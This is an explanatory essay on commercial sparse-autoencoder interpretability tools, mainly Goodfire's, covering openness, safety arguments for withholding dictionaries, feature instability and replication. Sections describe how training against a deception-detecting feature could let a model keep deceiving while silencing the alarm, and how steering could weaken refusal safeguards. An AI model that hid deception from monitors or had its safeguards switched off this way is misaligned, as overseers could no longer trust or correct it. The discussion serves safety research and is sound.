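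The notice gives no reason. By then, Goodfire had changed both its product and its opinion of steering. Balsam calls steering "cheating as a solution", because it proves a feature matters but leaves the model as flawed as before. He would rather change the training so that the model doesn't need correcting. This view may be why Goodfire stopped maintaining a public steering service for two older Llama models, but that is a guess.

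The January 2025 release greatly reduced the damage because the published dictionaries work without Ember. But Auto Steer and Goodfire's original labels were part of the service. Developers who had built applications on Ember had to rewrite them for other software, and researchers who had used Auto Steer in experiments could no longer rerun those experiments the same way.

### Collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

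Later that month, Goodfire published *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an engineering post about Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The post describes how Goodfire's engineers collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer in a single night and used them to train a dictionary. After compression, the activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

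Speed is the main difficulty. At 100 tokens per second, reading 3 billion tokens takes 347 days. Goodfire therefore used SGLang, an open-source program for running language models quickly, and added code to copy the activations out.

The engineers made this easier by preparing all the text in advance, so the model only had to process it. This is much faster than generating text, because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones in sequence. Kimi K2 Thinking is also too large for one GPU, so it is split across eight, each of which computes part of each result. Goodfire chose to copy the residual stream activations just after the GPUs had combined their parts, so it didn't have to combine them itself.

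To avoid delaying the model's computation, the modified program first copies each activation to a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, which is very quick. A second process then moves it to the computer's main memory, and a third writes it to disk. SGLang packs tokens from unrelated documents into one batch and cuts long documents into chunks, so the third process also separates the documents and labels each activation with its source and position. Researchers need these labels to tell which words each of the 3 billion activations came from.

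With this system, a machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such machines finished in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware. A lab with only one such machine would need two and a half days with this system and about ten weeks with the simpler method, so the code would be most valuable to groups with little hardware.

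Goodfire did not announce a release of that code, the activations or the dictionary. Its description is detailed enough to help a good engineer build something similar, and vLLM-Lens and Neuronpedia's interp-engine already offer open code for reading activations quickly. The dictionary is harder to replace. Goodfire used it to turn features up and down while the model was reasoning, and other researchers would have to train their own to repeat this.

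### Silico

Goodfire's current product is Silico, which began as an internal tool. Ember offered ready-made dictionaries for two models, while Silico gives customers an AI agent that does interpretability research on a model of their choice. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, the user states a research goal, and the agent plans experiments, runs them across several machines and returns results for the user to inspect. The agent can train sparse autoencoders and probes (small classifiers that detect one property in the activations), and trace a behaviour back to the training data.

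In May 2026, people could get access to Goodfire's Silico only by requesting it through the product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*. The request form, *Request early access to Silico*, asked applicants for their company and what they hoped to achieve. By August, individuals could subscribe. Verdantix, a research firm, describes Silico as downloadable software for individual researchers on macOS, with a separate version that companies can install on their own infrastructure.

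A subscription costs $1,000 a month, and the first two months were half price when Balsam discussed it on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the price covers a pool of credits, renewed each week, that users can spend on the agent or on GPUs. He expected each week's credits to cover five to ten autonomous experiments, or roughly $23 to $46 each at full price, and hoped to double the number of experiments within a month or two. Users who connect their own GPUs pay Goodfire nothing for computing. Goodfire also offers grants, mainly for life sciences and AI safety researchers. Balsam said the company wasn't making significant money at this price and hoped to lower it.

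Unlike a downloaded feature dictionary, the Silico program on a user's Mac is of little use without Goodfire's services and those of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the agent runs on. If Goodfire closed Silico as it closed Ember, subscribers would keep whatever code and results they had saved but lose the agent.

Much of what Goodfire now sells is know-how. Its researchers wrote all the agent's prompts and "skills" (instructions for particular kinds of task) by hand. Balsam says users notice the difference most in the agent's judgement about which experiments to run. Users can read the code behind each result and publish a project for others to copy and continue. One early user, Cameron Berg, studied whether models can detect when someone inserts a concept into their activations. The models seemed unable to detect the insertion, but they could name the concept when asked what it was. Another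 user had a model that began every answer with the same token because its training had gone wrong, and fixed it by editing its weights instead of retraining it.

Silico also makes Goodfire less dependent on dictionaries, and its researchers increasingly doubt that dictionaries are the best tool. Some of them have developed block-sparse featurizers, which describe each concept with several numbers instead of one and so can represent a circle or other shape. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further and argued that most single neurons in large language models have one main meaning after all. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers this work important but some reactions to it overblown. If Cammarata is right, researchers could learn much more than they expected from the neurons of any open model, and would have less need to train or buy a dictionary.

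### What Goodfire opened, kept and withdrew

Balsam told the podcast that "we've published nearly all of our research", and Goodfire does describe its methods at length, but it has been more selective about releasing files and software. Some of its results are also free to use, including EVEE, a public resource produced with the Mayo Clinic that contains predictions about 4.2 million genetic variants.

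| Project | Opened | Kept or sold | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research preview, 2024 | Description of the method | Dictionary for Llama 3 8B | Chat website |
| Ember, 2024 | Dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, without the features Goodfire considered toxic | Work on customers' own models | API, including Auto Steer |
| Paint With Ember, 2025 | Image-model dictionary and findings | | Web app |
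| Kimi K2 Thinking, 2026 | Description of the engineering | Code, activations and dictionary | |
| Silico, 2026 | Projects that users choose to share | The agent, by subscription | |
| EVEE, 2026 | Predictions for genetic variants | | |

Everything in the last column ran on Goodfire's own servers. The Kimi dictionary is different because Goodfire has never offered it to the public in any form. The company may have commercial reasons, or it may not have wanted the work of preparing and supporting a release.

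### Other organisations' choices

Gutenberg, another company, uses interpretability to analyse large collections of text, for instance to find out which chatbot behaviours users like. Its *Interpretability as a new paradigm for data science* explains the general idea with sparse autoencoders. Each active feature serves as a tag on a text, and an analyst can look for tags that are more common in one group of texts than another without choosing the tags in advance. Gutenberg says its production system uses proprietary techniques, so readers can try the published idea with any open dictionary but can't tell how closely their results would match what Gutenberg's customers get.

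Transluce, a non-profit, compiled WeirdChat, a collection of questions that language models reliably answer strangely. Balsam described one on the podcast: someone at a party has had four drinks, everyone else has had eight, and the person asks whether to drive home as the "sober" one. Models consistently say yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to a single neuron that became more active with the number of drinks, but not active enough. Increasing the neuron's activity corrected the answer, and Balsam says it had no side effects. Researchers can study such questions with any company's tools or with free ones, but the questions stop being useful once newer models answer them sensibly.

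## Safety reasons for withholding tools

A company that keeps a tool to itself may be protecting its income, trying to prevent harm, or both. To protect its income, it would keep whatever customers will pay for, whereas preventing harm would require keeping only the tools that are dangerous if misused and sharing the rest. Researchers argued about the safety motive at length in 2023, mostly on forums about AI risk. They worried that interpretability would help developers build more powerful models, that developers would train models to pass published tests, and that people would misuse steering.

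### Speeding up AI development

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, supports interpretability research but thinks some of it should eventually be secret. Put together from his comments and those of people who share his worry, the argument is:

1. Making advanced AI safe requires a much better understanding of how models work.
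2. The same understanding would help developers make models more capable.
3. Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, and the work is easier, so they would make more use of a published insight.
4. Nobody can take an insight back once it is public.

Soares guessed in 2023 that the field was not close to insights of this kind and that secrecy would slow its growth, so he did not conclude that researchers should stop publishing at once. But he expected the field to find serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and thought researchers would need to start keeping their work private before they found them. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) collected opinions from several researchers, including Soares, who said that interpretability researchers would ideally share their work freely with each other but not with the wider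 world, and would promise not to use it to advance capabilities.

Some evidence supports the second step. Two papers on new model designs credit Anthropic's work on induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will come next. One design inspired by that work is H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos). Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with $n^2$ for a text of $n$ tokens. H3 uses a state space model instead, and its computation grows with $n \log n$. However, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a model more interpretable that had also made it more capable.

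In September 2023, a forum post presented H3 as a case study, and one reader replied that, to their knowledge, no capability advance credited to interpretability had contributed to the best models. That reply is less reassuring now that some developers have built state space layers into commercial models, though they might have done so without the research on induction heads.

More recent examples come from people who consider them good news. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, defends the field partly by arguing that close study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". The essay concedes that much of this study was informal and unlike most interpretability research. Goodfire's work on reducing hallucinations is another possible example, but fewer hallucinations make a model both safer and more useful, so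 it is unclear which side of the argument this work supports. Neither example shows how much interpretability has sped up AI development overall.

Several commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought the worry was exaggerated. One pointed out that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so a result that saves both groups the same amount of work speeds up interpretability by a much larger proportion. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought people's choice of research mattered more than whether they published it. He wanted a large field with many academics in it, and said that getting good at interpretability was important enough to make him "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis".

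James Payor called Anthropic's papers on transformer circuits great work but thought publishing them had probably been "pretty harmful". He would rather recruit researchers through invitation-only workshops. A contributor who gave his name only as Lucius argued that interpretability had done little for either capabilities or safety because it was still very bad. If he is right, the risks and benefits will grow together as tools improve, and the lack of harm from weak tools doesn't show that strong ones will be harmless.

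Most of this debate was about ideas, and the case for withholding dictionaries is much weaker. Hobbhahn and Chan considered foundational insights the riskiest thing to publish and further examples of a known finding the least risky. They also expected a sparse coding scheme, the approach behind SAEs, to help capabilities less than a fundamental insight into transformers would. A dictionary trained by a published method gives a developer little that could improve the next model. Withholding a dictionary, unlike withholding an idea, also keeps users from helping to improve it. One commenter, quoting the blogger 1a3orn, argued that interpretability is partly a matter of building software, which gets better when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it.

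Companies have often done the opposite of what this argument recommends. Anthropic (for Haiku) and Goodfire (for Kimi K2 Thinking) published their methods but kept the dictionaries private. A company worried mainly about speeding up AI development would have been more careful about releasing the methods than the dictionaries.

### Training models to pass the test

Suppose feature $j$ in a dictionary becomes active when a model is deceiving someone, and a developer uses it as an alarm. If the developer adds the feature's strength $h_j$ to the training loss,

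$$L' = L_{task} + \lambda\,h_j,$$

training will push $h_j$ towards zero. The model can achieve this by deceiving less. It can also go on deceiving and represent the deception in a direction that the feature doesn't pick up. The alarm is silent in both cases, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the model has become honest. The same thing can happen more slowly without the extra term, if the developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the ones that set off the fewest alarms.

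Hobbhahn and Chan call this leaking the alignment test set, and recommend keeping some tests in reserve. They add that future models may read about the tests online, and that no filter on what models read is likely to be perfect. They consider both problems much less important than the effect on capabilities. Nanda has a similar concern about another way to monitor models, which is to read the reasoning they write out before answering. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he called this method convenient but "very fragile", and said developers must avoid anything that would stop it from working.

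Keeping a test secret helps only if the people training the model don't have it. Anthropic has Haiku's dictionaries, so keeping them private wouldn't stop it from training against them. Publishing them along with the model would let outsiders check whether an alarm still worked. The case for secrecy is stronger when an independent auditor tests another organisation's model, but even then the auditor doesn't need to withhold everything. Because repeat training runs can produce different features, an auditor could publish one dictionary and keep a second private. A model that had learned to avoid the public dictionary might still trigger an alarm based on the private one, though this isn't guaranteed.

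### Misusing steering

A published dictionary enables misuse only if it contains features connected with harmful content or the model's safeguards, and if changing those features changes the model's behaviour in the way the user wants. The result must also be something harmful that the user couldn't easily have got another way.

There is good evidence for the first two conditions. Goodfire wrote in 2024 that steering could bring out jailbreaks and additional capabilities, and worked with Haize Labs to use it for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. He and colleagues used steering to raise Qwen3's refusal rate with one feature, and a control that can strengthen safeguards may well be able to weaken them too.

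The last condition is doubtful for open models. Anyone who can run a dictionary on Llama already has Llama's weights and can retrain the model to behave differently. Steering also can't supply knowledge the model never learned, and at high strengths it damages what the model does know, as Goodfire's pirate experiment showed. When Goodfire put its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary online in December 2024, it judged that open dictionaries for the leading open models of the time didn't meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the base model did not seem capable enough.

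This seems a reasonable judgement, but Goodfire based it on the model's apparent ability and reported no test of whether steering increased the risk. It promised to develop safety evaluations as its work scaled up and base a "Responsible Scaling Plan" on them. The judgement doesn't apply to stronger models. If a model could give serious help with a dangerous task but normally refused, an easy way to turn off the refusal would matter more, even if it only saved the user time.

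### What Goodfire removed

Goodfire removed features from its hosted service that were associated with dangerous or explicit content and malicious behaviour. It also filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could request the removed features by email, and Goodfire said it would evaluate each request carefully.

Goodfire says it removed about 30% of the features from its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features, so neither is a count of harmful ones. If both dictionaries originally had 65,536 features, Goodfire removed about 19,700 from the first and 2,300 from the second. It trained both on the same chats, so most of the difference is probably due to dead features rather than harmful ones. Goodfire says most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of criminal content in the chatbot conversations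 used for training.

Goodfire applied the filtering to the downloadable weights as well as to the API. It states on the download pages for both the 70B dictionary and the smaller *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* that it removed toxic features before release. Input and output filters, by contrast, only work on a hosted service, because someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out.

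Goodfire probably blanked the removed features but left their slots in the file. Each feature in the 70B dictionary takes up about 65.5 kilobytes, so deleting 2,300 of them would have reduced the file from 4.3 GB to about 4.1 GB, but the published file is 4.3 GB. The feature numbers on Neuronpedia also still run past 65,000, whereas those of a shortened dictionary would have stopped at about 63,200.

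Neuronpedia's pages for features 978 and 44,478 show no label and no known activations. A blanked feature would look like this, but so would a dead one, and a rare one might too, since Neuronpedia tested this dictionary on only 1.28 million tokens. A researcher could learn more from the weights, because a dead feature normally keeps its nonzero weights from training, while a blanked one would probably have only zeros. But Goodfire says it removed some dead features too, so even a complete list of blanked features wouldn't show how many were harmful.

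The filter seems to have mainly targeted unpleasant content rather than everything relevant to safety. For example, the public dictionary still has a feature that Neuronpedia labels "will not lie". Removing a feature from the dictionary also doesn't remove the concept from Llama, which computes the same activations as before. The part of the activations that the missing feature would have described becomes part of the reconstruction error. Since the training conversations are public, a determined group could train its own unfiltered dictionary.

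Goodfire's filter can hinder safety research. If a researcher finds no feature for a type of crime, one possible reason is that the filter removed it. In an audit for hidden behaviours like those in AuditBench, the filter could remove the feature that would have revealed the behaviour.

Goodfire's motives were probably mixed. It was about to sell access to the same dictionaries, and a company with business customers has an obvious reason not to offer a control for graphic violence. But it gave the other features away and offered the removed ones to safety researchers, which fits a concern about harm better than a wish to protect income. That concern does not explain as well why Goodfire kept its feature labels for Ember, because the labels of harmless features pose no obvious danger.

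### How staged access could work

Goodfire's email offer is a simple form of staged access, in which an owner gives more access to people it trusts more. An owner could use several levels for a dictionary:

| Access | What outside researchers can do | What the owner can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Look up labels and example passages | Which features appear, and for how long |
| Hosted experiments | Test their own prompts and steer the model | Filters, usage records and each user's access |
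| Weights for approved researchers | Run any experiment and train the dictionary further | Only what a signed agreement covers |
| Public download | The same, and pass copies to others | Licence terms |

Dictionaries suit this arrangement because their features are easy to separate. An owner can publish a file with some features blanked and send the missing ones to approved researchers as a supplement. For the 70B dictionary, the supplement would be at most about 150 megabytes. If the public file kept its original numbering, the researchers could put each feature back in its place, and their results would still match those of people using the public version.

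For researchers, the main drawback of staged access is that others can't easily review or repeat work based on restricted features unless they get access too. Applying also takes time, and the owner decides who counts as a safety researcher. Goodfire's safety post gives no criteria and no deadline for an answer, which is likely to be harder on a student without a well-known supervisor than on an established group. An owner could also turn down a project that might embarrass it, and outsiders wouldn't know why. Owners would reduce these problems if they published their criteria, replied within a fixed time, let an outside panel make the decisions, and gave anyone reviewing an approved project the same access.

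A panel would also help with the conflict between safety and income. Stephen Casper, who also gave Hobbhahn and Chan his opinion, thought that work too risky to publish was often better left undone. He wrote that people who do such work should have no stake in any profits from it. A company that sells steering and also decides who may have its restricted features doesn't meet that standard, even if it makes each decision in good faith.

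## Whether commerce fragments shared infrastructure

Fragmentation here means that two groups can't combine their work because their tools, file formats or features don't match. A company can cause it by keeping a tool private or by building a rival to a public one. But some fragmentation would remain even if nobody sold anything, because two groups that train dictionaries on the same model with the same text and settings get partly different features.

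### Two runs, two sets of features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. To find the pairs, Paulo and Belrose compared directions by cosine similarity,

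$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A standard matching procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, then gave each feature exactly one partner in the other dictionary, choosing the pairs that made the average similarity as high as possible. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions led to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for both. That is an angle of at most about 46 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so few matches at this level are due to chance.

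Only 42% of the features were shared, and the figure was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even when nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. In one run, a feature responded to articles and other common words in legal text. Its description scored 0.91 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted where the feature was active. The feature's assigned partner in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A group that based a finding on the legal feature could not have pointed users of the other dictionary to an equivalent.

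The overlap grew with longer training and shrank as dictionaries got wider. If that trend continues, the very wide dictionaries that few organisations can afford to train will also be the hardest to reproduce. Google's Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in its first suite, so that suite can't be used to test this. The shared seed may also make features at neighbouring layers look more alike than they would with independent runs.

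Differences in width cause further mismatches. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope. They added features from a wider dictionary to a narrower one and measured the reconstruction error. A fall in error meant that the feature carried information the narrower dictionary lacked, while a rise meant that the information was already there and was now counted twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

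Wider dictionaries also merge concepts. Suppose a text mentions objects in three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can represent them with six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A wider dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training for sparsity favours the nine combined features, even though "blue" and "square" are simpler concepts than "blue square".

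Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a small SAE on the feature directions of the 49,152-feature dictionary. The small SAE expressed each direction as a sum of about four out of 2,304 simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included science, famous people and German. The sums explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

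Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose a width that suits the task. The advice is sensible, but two groups that follow it for different tasks will have features that don't correspond one to one, even if their dictionaries come from the same suite.

### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

A larger experiment had more encouraging results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Around 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run, and 10% in almost none.

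The unstable features were less important to the model. Removing them degraded the reconstructions much less than removing stable features did, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they are active. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to concern surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

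The unstable features as a group covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed, much as two grids laid at different angles can cover the same field. Two groups with different dictionaries still can't exchange these features one by one, but if most of the instability is of this kind, they disagree less about the model than a comparison of single features suggests.

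Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Longer training.** The unstable share fell at first, but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.
- **A different sparsity method.** Dictionaries with the plain ReLU design had almost no unstable features. At similar sparsity, however, they left 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK.
- **Pooling.** Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several runs, removed duplicates, kept the most repeatable ones and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary was more stable and reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.
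- **A penalty on large weights.** Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, raised the share of live features that recurred across three runs from under 2% to about 35% on Pythia-70M.

The last result is smaller in absolute terms because the penalty eliminated most of the dictionary's features. At the sparsity level where Jedryszek and Crook tested steering, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. 35% of those is about 600 features, while 2% of the full dictionary is about 330. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from a better dictionary size. Pooling keeps the dictionary at full size but requires several training runs, which would multiply the already high cost of a full suite.

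Researchers don't yet agree on which design is most stable or how to measure it. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a common score, the average similarity of matched pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{i=1}^{F} |\cos(a_i, a'_{m(i)})|,$$

where $m(i)$ is the partner of feature $i$ under the best one-to-one matching. TopK dictionaries reached 0.80 on a language model's activations. This doesn't mean that 80% of the features matched. If three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.2, the average would also be 0.80.

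Paulo and Belrose found the ReLU design more stable than TopK on real models, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues favour TopK, which scored 0.97 against 0.63 for the standard design on artificial data. But that data had exactly as many true features as the dictionary had slots, and nobody knows the true number for a language model.

| Source | Model and dictionary | Measure | Result |
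|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 features | Share matched in a second run, by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Average chance of reappearing in another run, by decoder only | 75% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 features before the penalty | Share of live features recurring across three runs | Under 2%; about 35% with the penalty |

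The models, widths, training lengths and counting rules all differ, and these differences are unrelated to selling software. The table can't show how much of the gap between 30% and 75% is due to any one of them.

### Formats and converters

Mismatched file formats are easier to fix. Suppose researchers use 10 dictionary formats and 8 tools, such as viewers, steering programs and circuit tracers. Without a common standard, every tool needs a converter for every format:

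$$10 \times 8 = 80.$$

With a standard in the middle, each format needs one converter into it and each tool needs one out of it:

$$10 + 8 = 18.$$

With eight tools in use, adding an eleventh format requires eight new converters if each format is converted separately for each tool, but only one if every format and tool converts through a shared standard. With only two formats and two tools, both approaches require four converters, so a young field has little reason to agree on a standard.

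A second standard would add only two converters, one in each direction between the standards, for a total of 20, as long as every format and tool connected to one of the two. A secret format is much worse because outsiders can't write a converter for it.

SAELens, the free library for loading dictionaries, already works as a partial standard. Decode Research asks users who need a dictionary from another library to write a loader for it, and to contribute the loader if it works well. Google, the largest commercial supplier of open dictionaries, includes SAELens code in its loading instructions for Gemma Scope 2. Interp-engine's standard hook points serve a similar purpose for models.

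A converter changes only how a file stores its numbers. It can't add features that a dictionary lacks, so even a perfect file format standard would have left 58% of the Pythia features unmatched.

### What companies and public projects have built twice

Much of the duplication in this field has no commercial motive. Neuronpedia lists dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B from both EleutherAI and Fudan University's OpenMOSS team, and neither organisation sells them. Goodfire added a dictionary for the chat version. Researchers can also choose among several free training libraries, including SAELens, EleutherAI's sparsify and dictionary_learning. Karvonen, who works on dictionary_learning, recommends it for experiments because adding a new type of SAE takes a single file of about 350 lines. Researchers who mainly want to load published dictionaries have different needs, so having more than one library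 is reasonable.

Goodfire's Ember is a clearer case of commercial duplication, because Neuronpedia had to label the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary a second time. This probably cost little, since at EleutherAI's estimated rates, labelling 65,536 features costs about $57 with Llama or $370 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bigger problem is that readers may find the same feature under two names.

Goodfire's internal circuit tracer also overlaps with public ones. Goodfire used it to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a larger number. Lindsey and colleagues report that the study found many narrow features, including one that is active when the starting year is close to 11 and favours larger numbers, and another that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for the task. Others can't run Goodfire's code, but GPT-2 and the method are both open, so they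 could repeat the study with a public library.

Companies also duplicate each other's work even when they release it openly. OpenAI and Meta each published a program for the central calculation in sparse dictionaries, which multiplies a few active features by a large matrix. In EleutherAI's test, both programs took 0.84 seconds for the forward calculation. For the backward calculation, which training also needs, Meta's took 1.81 seconds and OpenAI's took 3.62. EleutherAI still thought OpenAI's was easier to add in some cases. Google DeepMind wrote its own version for the JAX programming framework, while most public interpretability tools use PyTorch. That split results from the software Google's engineers use, and would exist even if they gave everything away.

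### The joint survey and shared benchmarks

The best evidence that companies can coordinate is the joint survey of circuit tracing that Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published in August 2025. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that four teams divided up the development and testing of eleven types of transcoder. If each team had tested all eleven alone, they would have needed 44 rounds of testing.

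The shared setup made the results comparable. For GPT-2, the teams trained most types at roughly equal numbers of parameters on 100 million tokens and tested them on 260 prompts. They scored each type by how much of the influence in its attribution graphs came from the prompt and how much came from reconstruction errors:

$$R = \frac{I_{prompt}}{I_{prompt} + I_{error}}$$

A higher score means the graph explains more of the output through features. Skip connections, which Google later used in some Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, reduced the reconstruction error but generally didn't improve this score on GPT-2, though they helped somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B.

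The survey also reports failures, which companies have less reason to include in their own announcements. In one, the researchers trained transcoders further so that a model using them would make predictions closer to the original model's. The gap, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graph score got slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705. Other groups now know to expect little from that approach, at least in this form.

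Besides the open cross-layer transcoders, the collaborators released an EleutherAI training library for groups with few GPUs. The groups did coordinate on this release, and Neuronpedia has continued to announce joint projects with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. But coordinating on this release was easy because Anthropic had already published the method, the models were small and open, and nobody had to give up a product. Lin, who described the benefits, also runs the shared platform.

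Teams compute quality scores in different ways, a problem that shared benchmarks address. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led *SAEBench* (2025), which runs the same set of tests on any dictionary. The tests measure, for example, how well a few features can classify text, how well a feature's label predicts when it is active, and whether narrow features activate in place of a general one that should cover the same cases. The project drew on others' infrastructure, taking its training code from dictionary_learning and displaying its results in a browser that Lin built on Neuronpedia. Both Gerasimov and colleagues and Jedryszek and Crook used the benchmark to check whether their more stable dictionaries were still useful.

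SAEBench's original tests do not check whether a feature reappears in another run. A dictionary can therefore score well and still have many features that nobody else will find. Song and colleagues want researchers to report this stability routinely. They point out that labels have to be redone for every new dictionary unless its features match the old ones.

### How much commerce adds

Commerce does not make features unstable, and it has done little to split file formats. Google supports the public library, and Neuronpedia hosts several companies' dictionaries. Commerce adds modestly to duplicated software. Goodfire's private circuit tracer has public equivalents, for example, but free projects also duplicate each other.

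Large companies also reduce the mismatch between groups' dictionaries when they publish one that many groups adopt. If each group had trained its own dictionary for Gemma 2, their findings would be much harder to compare.

Withholding dictionaries does the most damage, and the instability of features makes it worse. Anyone with two weights files for the same layer can calculate which features correspond, as these studies did, or pool the most repeatable ones, but nobody outside the company can do this with a private file. Outsiders also can't reliably replace a withheld dictionary by training their own, because training doesn't always produce the same features. A group that trained a new dictionary for Goodfire's layer of Kimi K2 Thinking would probably be missing some of the features Goodfire used in its experiments, and could not tell which ones. For a closed model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku,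 outsiders can't even train a replacement.

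## Whether findings become locked behind products

A finding is locked behind a product if other researchers need the product to check it. Goodfire's Ember is a good test case because at least four studies relied on the company's hosted tools before it deprecated the service in February 2026.

### What a repeat requires

To repeat an experiment that uses features, a researcher needs:

- the same model, at the same numerical precision
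- the same dictionary
- the numbers of the features
- the labels, if the original researchers used them to choose or interpret features
- the steering procedure, including the layer, the strength and the exact change to the activations
- the prompts and the method of scoring the answers

Researchers need to get similar rates under the same conditions, but they rarely need to reproduce every answer word for word, because models generate text partly at random.

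Errors and unclear details in a paper can make this harder. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran part of *The Secret Agenda* on a 70-billion-parameter Llama compressed to 4 bits per number. Their reference list identifies it as Llama 3.1, but the 70B dictionary they used was trained on Llama 3.3, so a reader can't be sure which model to download. They also write that they steered Llama 3.3 70B with "LlamaScope", Fudan University's suite for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Since they worked in Goodfire's dashboard, they almost certainly used Goodfire's dictionary.

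### Steering reports of subjective experience

The best-known study to use Ember is probably *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), by Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt of AE Studio, a private company. They found that commercial models such as GPT-4o often claimed to have subjective experience after a prompt told them to focus on their own focusing. To test whether the models were only playing a role, they gave Llama 3.3 70B the same prompt, steered it with features for deception and roleplay, and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?"

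Turning up these features led Llama to claim it was conscious less often, whereas it should have done so more often if the claims were roleplay. In the main test, each trial adjusted two to four of the features, chosen at random. Llama said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down and in 16% of 50 trials with them turned up.

Most of what a repeat needs is still available:

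| Item | What the study used | What others can do without Ember |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B | Download it from Meta |
| Dictionary | Goodfire's, through Ember | Download it or use Neuronpedia |
| Features | Six shown by label, such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" | Look them up if they have the numbers; otherwise they must match the labels first |
| Labels | Goodfire's | Search Neuronpedia's own labels, which may differ |
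| Steering | Strengths from −0.6 to 0.6 | Approximate them, because the scale was Ember's |
| Prompts | Published in full | Copy them |
| Scoring | A yes-or-no question | Ask the same question |

The labels are a problem because Goodfire released them only through Ember. Researchers who used the service may still have copies. Otherwise, a researcher could search Neuronpedia's labels for deception and roleplay, or compare which features are active on honest and deceptive text. Either method could produce a different set of features, since DeLeeuw and colleagues tested more than 100 deception-related features in Goodfire's dashboard. The researcher would also have to choose the features before asking the question about consciousness, because trying many and keeping those that gave the expected answer would prove very little.

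The steering procedure is uncertain in two ways. Berg and colleagues write that they added a scaled version of each feature. If $d_k$ is the feature's direction and $b$ the amount added, the new activation is

$$\tilde{x} = x + b\,d_k.$$

Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a guide to Ember, instead has users "set" features to values such as 0.5. Setting a feature with current strength $h_k$ to a value $v$ gives

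$$\tilde{x} = x + (v - h_k)\,d_k.$$

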